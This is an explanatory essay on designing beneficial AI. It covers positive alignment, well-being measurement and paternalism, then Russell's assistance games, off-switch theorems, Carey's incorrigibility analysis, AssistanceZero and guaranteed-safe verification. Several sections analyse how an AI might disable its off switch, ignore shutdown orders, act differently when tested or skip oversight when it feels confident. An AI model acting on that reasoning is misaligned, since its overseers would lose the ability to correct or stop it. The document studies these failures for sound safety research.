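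The model combines parts of two of Parfit's theories. Its minimums resemble an objective list, and $M$ resembles a global desire theory. But it measures benefit by the options Ana has before she chooses, so she would have benefited from the meal planner even if she then watched television every night. This protects her from software that dictates how she should live, but a researcher who wants to know whether her life improved will have to look beyond the model. London and Heidari also treat her values as fixed, and they do not intend the model to be used as an automatic compliance test. They warn that if Ana comes to depend on the planner to stay in her own home, its faults become a serious threat to her, even if the task looked trivial at first.

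### A research programme for flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) ask in *Positive Alignment* how developers could train language models to support flourishing. The group includes people from Oxford and other universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in their own names. They define positive alignment as developing AI that stays safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". "Polycentric" means that many legitimate bodies share oversight, so no single company or government sets the values for everyone.

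They mainly object that existing safety work provides a "floor without ceiling", because it defines what a model must not do but not what an excellent model would do. They accept that the floor is real progress, and report that refusals of harmful requests have risen from almost none in the first language models to more than 97% in current ones. But a model can pass every safety test and still flatter or distract its users. They compare this with the history of psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century and then found that tools for diagnosing illness could not show what a good life is. They also point out that safety rules contain unstated values, since a model that refuses to help build a bomb may still help someone run a factory farm more efficiently.

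The complaint is a little unfair, because companies already train models to be helpful as well as harmless, and Laukkonen and colleagues themselves include learning from human feedback among existing approaches to positive alignment. Their better point is that this training aims at what people prefer, and people may prefer flattery over truth or a quick answer over real understanding.

They propose changes at every stage of development:

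- **Data.** Developers would add good material as well as removing bad. They would give more weight to cooperative discussion and to ethical writing from many cultures, generate examples where these are scarce, and build filters that can tell moral depth from mere politeness.
- **Training.** This work would begin in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because abilities such as moral reasoning start to form there. Later, developers would reward traits such as honesty separately instead of merging them into one score. They would also use records of long relationships with users, so that a model could learn when to resist a momentary request that conflicts with a user's stated long-term goals.
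- **Evaluation.** Researchers would follow people over time and measure whether their lives improved, as well as testing the model's own reasoning.

If Ana said in spring that she wanted to finish her memoirs, an assistant trained this way might mention them in autumn when she asked for another television series.

Laukkonen and colleagues set out an agenda and report no model trained with the whole method. They suggest that positive aims could prevent faults such as flattery before they appear, but they rely on an analogy with studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, which is weak evidence about neural networks. They also decline to choose between theories of welfare. They list perfectionism as a fourth family and describe all four as reinforcing one another. In their account, virtue helps people reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. That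 is often true, but the theories conflict over Ana's letters, and a developer would have to either reward the system for writing them or penalise it.

### Measuring whether lives improve

Psychologists usually measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are or how they feel, sometimes daily. A hedonist might be content with that. A desire theorist would also want to know whether people's lives are going as they wish, and a list theorist would have to check things people cannot report, such as whether their letters are real. The broader surveys of flourishing that Laukkonen and colleagues draw on cover physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships.

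IEEE 7010, a recommended practice that the professional body IEEE published in 2020, gives engineers a procedure for assessing how a system affects human well-being. A team consults users and other people affected by its system, then chooses indicators of well-being from areas such as health, work, community and satisfaction with life. It collects data on those indicators over time, including both people's own reports about their lives and facts about their circumstances, and uses the results to change the system. The practice sets no pass mark, so a company that follows it may still have to decide how much harm to friendships a gain in income would justify.

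Benchmarks for language models instead grade the text that models produce. Laukkonen and colleagues describe current tests of flourishing, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark of 2025, as largely limited to single-turn exchanges of one question and one answer. For MoReBench, also from 2025, experts wrote guides for scoring how a model reasons about moral problems under five ethical frameworks, rather than whether its verdict matches one correct answer. Such tests can be used to compare how wise different models' answers are, but not to measure whether anyone's life went better.

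An AI system's benchmark score can rise while its users' lives get no better. Suppose a benchmark includes a message from a lonely person, and graders give high marks to a warm reply that suggests phoning a friend. Developers train the next version to write such replies more persuasively, and its score goes up. Ana, a user, now enjoys talking to it so much that she phones her friends less. The benchmark would not detect this, because each reply is excellent and the harm builds up over months. User surveys can also mislead. If the unhappiest users give up an app, the average well-being of those who remain will be higher even if nobody's life has changed.

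Laukkonen and colleagues want studies that follow users for long enough to distinguish a "scaffold for growth" from a "crutch", as some recent chatbot trials have begun to do. Researchers would track autonomy, resilience and skill as well as mood and loneliness. The skill measures would be similar to the tests needed to answer Guest's question about displacement. Because such studies are slow, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest signs that a developer could check sooner. One is whether a conversation leaves users feeling more autonomous, competent and connected to other people. Another is whether a system helps people finish a task while teaching them to do it alone next time. A team would still need the long studies to confirm that these signs predict a better life later.

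### Paternalism and who decides

Designing AI to serve people's welfare instead of their wishes invites paternalism, which a single company could impose on millions of people at once. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system could contain hidden assumptions about how to live, push everyone towards a narrow set of values, and present the pressure as kindness.

A theory of welfare does not by itself permit paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very elitist view of the good life and also believe that nobody may ever interfere with another person for their own good. A list theorist can also put autonomy on the list, so that interference makes the person worse off in one respect even when it works. This makes paternalism harder to justify but does not rule it out, because another good on the list could outweigh the loss of autonomy.

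London and Heidari use the case of two friends on a subway platform to describe when it is justified to interfere with someone's choice for her own good. One friend wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in conversation that she boards the downtown train, and the other pulls her off. This is acceptable because the second friend knows what the first would choose given her considered values, the first is unaware of a fact that would change her choice, there is no time to tell her, and pulling her off is proportionate, whereas stopping the whole train would not be. A car that brakes when its driver is distracted can meet the same conditions. A chatbot rarely can, because it is already in conversation with the person and could tell her what she has missed.

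People can also restrict themselves in advance. Ana might ask her assistant to disconnect calls that look like scams because she knows one could fool her. It would be different if Ana preferred privacy but her family, who cared more about her safety than she did, installed a system that reported her movements to them.

Laukkonen and colleagues base their reply to the objection on this kind of consent. They think users and communities should decide which goals a system pursues. One person might ask for an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might authorise it to hold them to their long-term aims. They imagine a market in which outside organisations supply sets of values that people can add to a general model, such as a package for homeschooling parents. Groups can also write values together. In a project with Anthropic, a thousand Americans, chosen to reflect the population,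 helped draft principles for a language model. The resulting model showed less bias on several social measures and performed equally well on standard tests.

Letting users write their own conception of the good life removes much of the paternalism, but some remains. Users who never state one get the developer's default, and a child whose parents buy a package has not written any of it. Even a charter written by a thousand people is someone else's idea of the good for most of the model's users.

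The reply also makes the welfare view look much closer to a preference view. If Ana decides what flourishing means for her and the system helps her pursue it, the system is satisfying a preference, although a reflective one about her life as a whole. A global desire theorist would see no difference between the two views. Laukkonen and colleagues do keep some limits that users cannot remove. They say systems must remain safe, and they reject satisfying preferences "regardless of whether they are appropriate or not". But a person who wants AI to satisfy considered preferences could also accept limits that protect other people.

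A hedonist or list theorist still disagrees with the preference view about what counts as success. Suppose Ana decides, after careful thought, that she wants no company but the assistant, and tells it to stop suggesting that she see her friends. A developer who accepts user authorship would let it obey. If she is lonelier and in worse health a year later but stands by her decision, someone who measures benefit by considered preferences has no reason to call the assistant a failure. A hedonist or list theorist would say that it made her life worse, even if it was right to obey her.

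## Human-compatible AI: machines that pursue preferences they are unsure of

Russell's human-compatible machines would serve people's preferences while recognising that their estimate of those preferences may be wrong. Philosophers dispute whether preferences are the right measure of a person's good, but Russell's argument starts from a more practical worry about what a capable machine does when somebody gives it the wrong objective.

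### Why Russell rejects fixed objectives

Most AI research follows what Russell calls the standard model. People give a machine an objective, such as a goal to reach or a score to maximise, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* traces this model to a familiar idea of human intelligence, that people are intelligent insofar as their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. Researchers applied the same idea to machines and supplied the objectives themselves.

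Russell thinks nobody can specify a machine's objectives completely and correctly. According to CHAI's *Our Research*, "no one knows how to turn 'be good for humanity' into an optimization problem", so developers use a proxy such as clicks or dollars. Russell's example is a social media feed that maximises clicks, which it can do by learning what people like, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. A more capable system will be better at both, so under the standard model improving the AI can make the outcome worse.

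A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist correction. A robot that must fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so its best plan may include disabling the off switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

Russell responds by changing one word in the definition. Machines are beneficial, he says, to the extent that "their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives", where the standard model has "their objectives". Since people cannot hand over their objectives in full, the machine has to pursue them without knowing exactly what they are. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for such a machine:

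1. Its only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It is uncertain at the start what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell's earlier lecture, *Provably Beneficial AI*, referred to "human values" instead of preferences and called behaviour the best source of information about them rather than the ultimate one. In both versions, the machine has no aims of its own, so it has no independent reason to keep running.

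Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the machine can learn more about what people want. If it could never learn more, it could average over the possibilities and then behave like any standard machine. But people keep providing evidence, for example by answering a question, correcting a mistake or reaching for the off switch.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by a group including Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, turned these principles into a formal model. It defined a two-player game for a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The table lists the game's parts, using the example of a household robot clearing the attic of Ana, the retired woman from the earlier examples.

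| Symbol | Meaning | In Ana's attic |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | Where each box is |
| $A^H$ and $A^R$ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Ana can point or answer; the robot can carry, ask or wait |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | A box the robot carries out will probably end up in the skip |
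| $\Theta$ | The possible values of a preference parameter $\theta$, which only the human observes | Every view Ana might have about what to keep |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward, which both players share | How well the result suits Ana |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | The prior, a probability distribution over starting states and preferences, which both players know | What the robot assumes about Ana before it meets her |
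| $\gamma$ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less a tidy attic next month counts than one today |

The game starts with a random draw of a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from the prior. At each step, both players see the state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward. Each player also sees the other's action, and the robot updates its probabilities for $\theta$. An optimal pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

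The human in this model knows $\theta$, but the model only requires her to act on her preferences, so it is compatible with Russell's claim that people cannot state their objectives. Ana can recognise a box she wants to keep without being able to write a rule that covers every box.

Assistance games developed from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using this method alone. First, a robot that adopted the reward it inferred from a person's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed aim of serving the human solves this. Second, the method assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the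 spare beans are, and the robot would do better to ask what the buttons do.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with no idea of $\theta$ and assumed she was working efficiently would then conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her less efficient choice raises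 the total from 47.84 to 51 because it teaches the robot more about her preferences.

Nobody has to program the teaching separately. Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning.

### The off-switch result

The same researchers applied this reasoning to the coffee robot's off switch. In the model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse, the robot is considering one action, which has value $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$ and the robot does not. The robot has three choices:

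- It can act without asking, which is worth the average value $E[U]$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human lets it go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative, so she ends up with whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. Waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$.

For every possible value of $U$, the larger of $U$ and 0 is at least as great as $U$ and at least as great as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

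$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

So waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the robot is about to throw out some of Ana's boxes. There is a 0.6 probability, by the robot's estimate, that they are rubbish and throwing them out is worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that they hold her old letters and throwing them out is worth −20. The expected value of throwing them out without asking is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, Ana approves only when the boxes are rubbish, so the expected value of asking is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

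The result depends on Ana's decision carrying information about $U$. A power cut also switches the robot off, but it is equally likely whether the boxes hold letters or rubbish. If the robot waits and the power stays on with probability $p$, waiting is worth $pE[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch within Ana's reach but no reason to expose itself to power cuts.

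### When people make mistakes

Ana is becoming forgetful. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whatever is in the boxes. The table compares the robot's choices when it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.6 and of 0.95.

| | Probability of good outcome 0.6 | Probability of good outcome 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Ana if she is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
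| Ask Ana if she errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

If the probability is 0.95, the robot does better by acting than by asking, because asking is worth $0.95 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 7.4$. It would ask only if Ana erred less than about 9.5% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, it would ask as long as she erred less than about 43% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected this. They describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also use a more realistic model of error than a flat 20%, in which people choose wrongly mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

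$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

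If the robot is certain of $U$, the variance is zero and any chance of human error stops it deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the human has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper recommends against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that asked about every box would do little for Ana. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made the robot defer more but reduced its value, and its value fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

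### Errors in the machine's own model

The robot makes these comparisons with its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that the boxes are rubbish, but a badly chosen prior leads the robot to 0.95. It calculates a value of 8.5 for acting and 7.4 for asking, so it clears the attic without asking. At a probability of 0.6, the values are −2 for acting and 3.2 for asking, so the robot should have asked Ana first.

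Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error can make a machine ignore a shutdown order. In Carey's example, a safe option is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$. Since $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The machine's copy of the reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which makes it score the risky option as $2 + 52\theta$. This score exceeds 1 for either value of $\theta$, so a machine with this error takes the risky option whatever the human tells it.

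Learning doesn't help, because if the human objects and the machine correctly infers that $\theta = 1$, its score for the risky option rises to 54. The faulty function and the bad value of $\theta$ coincide in 5% of games, and losing 50 in those games lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average. Adding a shutdown order that the machine can ignore doesn't change this.

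Carey then considers a machine whose programmers have hard-coded it to obey shutdown orders. The human can ask for the safe option and shut the machine down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the machine cannot avoid the situation in which the human can shut it down. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. Engineers could instead make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the machine would have expected from carrying on, but then even a slight gain from avoiding the shutdown button would be enough reason to avoid it.

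The off-switch theorem is still true, but it assumes that the machine starts with the right model and updates it correctly. Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for cases in which assumptions like these fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept part of this argument. They warn that an overconfident system will be difficult to correct, and they list errors in the model as a topic for future work.

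*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which Russell co-wrote, offers a partial remedy. A robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. Designers who would rather have too much obedience than too little should therefore give the robot a richer model. The robot can also follow orders at first while checking whether its model predicts them, and keep deferring if the model predicts badly. Carey replies that this check can fail. A machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will see the human choose what looks like the same action every time, conclude that its predictions are perfect, and then carry out the bad action.

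Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could feasibly be described within the assistance framework. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries another way to make goals corrigible, so that an AI pursuing them lets people change its goals or shut it down. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block changes to its goals without losing any reward, then maximises that predicted reward one step at a time. Actually blocking a change gains it nothing, because the prediction already assumes that changes are blocked. Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds and, through prompts, on language models.

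### A machine with nothing left to learn

A different objection applies even when the machine's model is correct. The robot defers to Ana because it can learn from her answer. Once it has opened every box and read every label, it has nothing left to learn from her, and if she sometimes errs, it does better to ignore her. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, made this argument against CHAI in *Problem of Fully-Updated Deference*. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that claims to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It might ask people which colour they like, but it would have no reason to listen if they objected to the paperclips.

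The machine might stop deferring to a human before it has learned everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their model makes the human's decision the only source of information about the objective. If there are other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. If the good outcome has probability 0.6 and searching the boxes would give the robot the wrong answer 10% of the time, searching and then deciding is worth 4.6, compared with 3.2 for asking a forgetful Ana.

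They also give a reason to keep the switch even when a machine knows a person's preferences perfectly. The machine may still lack some fact about the world. A robot could know exactly how much Ana values her letters and not know that they are in the box marked "curtains". As long as she knows something relevant that the robot does not, it can learn from her decision.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* largely accepts that a machine should judge when to obey in the long run, though a car should give way when its owner takes over because it is driving too fast in snow. A machine with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. On this view, a machine that rightly overrules a confused person is working as intended.

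That defence is sound if the machine has learned what people want. But a machine with a faulty model could become just as confident by the same steps, and no one could tell from its confidence whether its model was faulty. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether designers can make the model good enough that the machine still defers when it is wrong.

### When the machine knows things the person does not

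The analysis so far has assumed that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, drops that assumption and finds that a correct machine may avoid oversight even when the human never errs.

In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

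| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code averages −1 on version 1.0, so the person says no, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person says yes. The overall average is 1. The best plan, which averages 7/4, is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. This plan gives up oversight in one case where the person would have used it, because legacy code does slight harm on version 2.0.

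The assistant could fix this by saying which code it has. The person could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever one player can pass on everything it has observed. Partial fixes, such as giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or letting the two exchange short messages, can each make the machine defer less often in the best plan. However, more information or communication never lowers the payoff they can expect.

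All this assumes that asking has no downside. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original result needs this assumption. In Ana's case, with a probability of 0.95 and perfect answers, asking is worth only 1 more than acting. A robot that took her time into account would therefore stop asking once the harm of interrupting her exceeded 1.

### AssistanceZero

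For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the machine has to plan for every preference the human might have. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) presented a method that reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor and did not require the human to be rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier studies still involved fewer than 20 possible goals. They built a game based on Minecraft, the block-building game, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

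A human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human sees the plan. Both gain a point when either places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one when either makes a mistake. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, need little knowledge of the plan, while decoration needs a lot.

The best version of PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, built only 7% of the house. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the program uses those predictions to search through possible futures. It adapts AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess in a similar way but was given the rules and the score. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero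 built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

The choice of simulated human strongly affected how well the assistant performed. Models based on the assumption that people act almost optimally built houses much faster than real people, and assistants trained with them performed worst. Models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combination of imitation and planning, which completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. They then compared three ways of training an assistant to work with this model.

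| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action, like a code-completion tool | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The study also included sixteen human participants, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often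 removed the others.

This is good evidence that a machine can solve a large assistance game and that the resulting assistant helps people. The comparison with ordinary training is weaker, because the imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, and Laidlaw and colleagues left out full RLHF because it did not fit the game easily. The experiment also does not test Russell's main worry, since the participants had an exact plan in front of them, the reward measured exactly how far the building was from that plan, and the assistant had no off switch to disable.

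### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues left language models for future work, but they describe a possible approach. The messages in a conversation would be the players' actions, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task, known to the user but not the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. This training would give the assistant a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge would have the true description.

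The plan brings back part of the problem Russell wanted to avoid. Somebody has to write the task descriptions, and the judge scores success against them. If the descriptions leave out what people care about, the assistant will learn to meet the descriptions instead of people's preferences.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) carries out a narrower version by defining a "conversational assistance game", in which a language-model agent, which may also be acting on the user's behalf, decides when a clarifying question is worth asking. Ana's robot faced the same choice, but here the user's intent is written in ordinary language. The agent relies on an internal model of the user, and a separate simulator plays the user in the benchmarks, so the agent cannot succeed merely by having a perfect copy of the user. However, simulated users still differ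 greatly from real ones, who may tire of questions.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without guessing the user's goal. The assistant writes only code that a language model can predict with high confidence, and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. This method needs no prior over preferences, so it cannot fail because such a prior is wrong. However, the assistant cannot use what it might have learned about this particular programmer's aims, and it may write predictable code that the programmer does not want. The aim of leaving people with more choices is closer to the human-centred definition than to Russell's.

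*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly, where the assistant sees only the human's actions. It presents the first learning algorithms proven to be efficient in this setting. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that plays its part perfectly. A robot that has to learn its part in a large game may fall well short of that, and the theorem does not establish how such a robot would treat its off switch.

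## Provably beneficial AI: what is proved, and what a proof leaves out

Researchers use "provably beneficial" for two kinds of claim. One is a theorem about an idealised design, such as the off-switch theorem, which holds for any robot that fits the model, whether or not anyone builds one. The other is a guarantee about a particular existing system. For instance, engineers have proved that seL4, a small program at the core of some operating systems, meets its specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

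The theorem is about benefit because the robot's reward is the human's own, but real people and machines may not fit its assumptions. The seL4 proof applies to code that runs on real computers, but it does not establish whether the helicopter's mission benefits anyone.

### Russell's red lines

Russell wants guarantees for real systems. In *AI*, a July 2024 talk, he argued that people must keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and that the only way to do so is to build provably beneficial AI, with "formal mathematical guarantees" (Russell, 2024). He thinks engineers should build systems to be safe from the start. Making a finished black box safe seems to him as hopeless as making the contents of an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He was more cautious in what he claimed for assistance games: he thought researchers could prove "under certain assumptions" that people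 would be happy with the result, and said such machines were still some distance from replacing chatbots.

In the same talk, Russell said that regulators cannot simply ask for a proof that a system is safe, because "safe is too general a property to define" and depends on context and culture. He suggested they instead ask for a proof that the system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, or advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. Crossing a red line should be so clearly unsafe that politicians can defend the line against industry lobbying, and ideally the line should be precise enough for software to detect a violation.

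The developer would have to supply the proof before release, just as makers of medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe. Regulators might also require a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch as a backup. To stop people who ignore the rules, Russell would use proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which each program comes with a proof and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid.

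Some of his red lines are easier to define than others. To stop a system from breaking into other computers, an engineer could list the machines it may contact and prove that it contacts no others. A rule against helping terrorists is harder to define, because whether an answer about chemistry helps a terrorist depends on what the terrorist already knows. A proof would therefore need a model of people as well as software. Red lines also leave out much of what "beneficial" means, since a system could respect all of them and still give terrible medical advice.

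### The parts of a guaranteed safe system

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that cover more than a few red lines. They think testing cannot provide enough confidence, because testers can miss a serious fault and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade as they developed better theory.

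They define a guaranteed safe AI system as having four parts. The table illustrates them with Shneiderman's pain pump, which gives a hospital patient morphine on request.

| Symbol | Formal role | In the pump |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$, the policy | Maps everything the system has observed and done to a probability distribution over its next action | The program that decides whether to give a dose |
| $m$, the world model | Maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation | A description of the clock, the valve and the patient |
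| $\psi$, the specification | Gives each pair of policy and world model a value from 0 to 1 | The probability of an overdose |
| $V_\psi$, the verifier | Computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$ and returns a set of possible values | A proof that the probability is at most 0.001 |

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a range people have agreed to permit. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it must simplify, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

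The world model returns a set of probability distributions because the probabilities are sometimes unknown. For example, engineers can't know how likely a patient is to squeeze the pump's trigger at a given moment. The model can allow every pattern of squeezing, and the verifier must then show that the pump is safe under all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general this way, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

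The paper grades the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give if it worked. Many of the strongest options are also the hardest to achieve.

| Component | Weak options | Intermediate options | Strong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, which a machine may have learned and experts may have audited | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physics, or no model because the specification covers every possible world |
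| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Formal rules for a few properties, or rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Formal rules for comprehensive safety, or a statement of everything humans might want in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | None, or various kinds of testing | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | A search with known coverage after a limited time, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

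One system can mix levels, for instance by using strict physics for its sensors and a looser model of its users. Relying on judges' intuitions resembles learning from human feedback. At the other extreme, a specification of everything humans might want would turn a proof of safety into a proof of benefit, but someone would first have to settle all the disputes about welfare, preferences and values.

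### From specification to certificate

Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital specifies that a patient must never receive more than 7 milligrams of morphine in any 60 minutes. The program records the time of the last dose. When the patient squeezes the trigger, the pump gives 1 milligram if at least ten minutes have passed since that dose, and otherwise gives nothing.

The world model assumes that the clock is accurate, the valve releases exactly 1 milligram per dose, and the patient gets no morphine from anywhere else. It allows the patient to squeeze at any time. The certificate is a short argument that a computer can check:

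1. Successive doses are always at least ten minutes apart. This is true before the first dose. A refusal adds no dose, so it cannot make the statement false, and the program gives a dose only when ten minutes have passed.
2. Eight doses have seven gaps between them, so they take at least 70 minutes.
3. No period of 60 minutes can therefore contain eight doses, and the patient gets at most 7 milligrams.

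If the hospital had written 6 milligrams instead of 7, the proof would have failed, because a patient who squeezed exactly every 10 minutes from minute 0 to minute 60 would get seven doses. Tests with random squeezes could easily miss that pattern.

Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, so people don't have to understand the whole proof or trust the AI that found it. They also don't have to understand the system the proof covers. The same proof would hold if a neural network chose when to offer a dose, as long as every dose still had to pass through the lockout program.

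This works because a simple lockout is enough for this property. Proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable is much harder, because nobody can write out the argument by hand. Ammann suggests training a second network to serve as the certificate. One such certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives a number for each state of the system. If a checker can show that this number keeps falling until the system settles, the system is stable.

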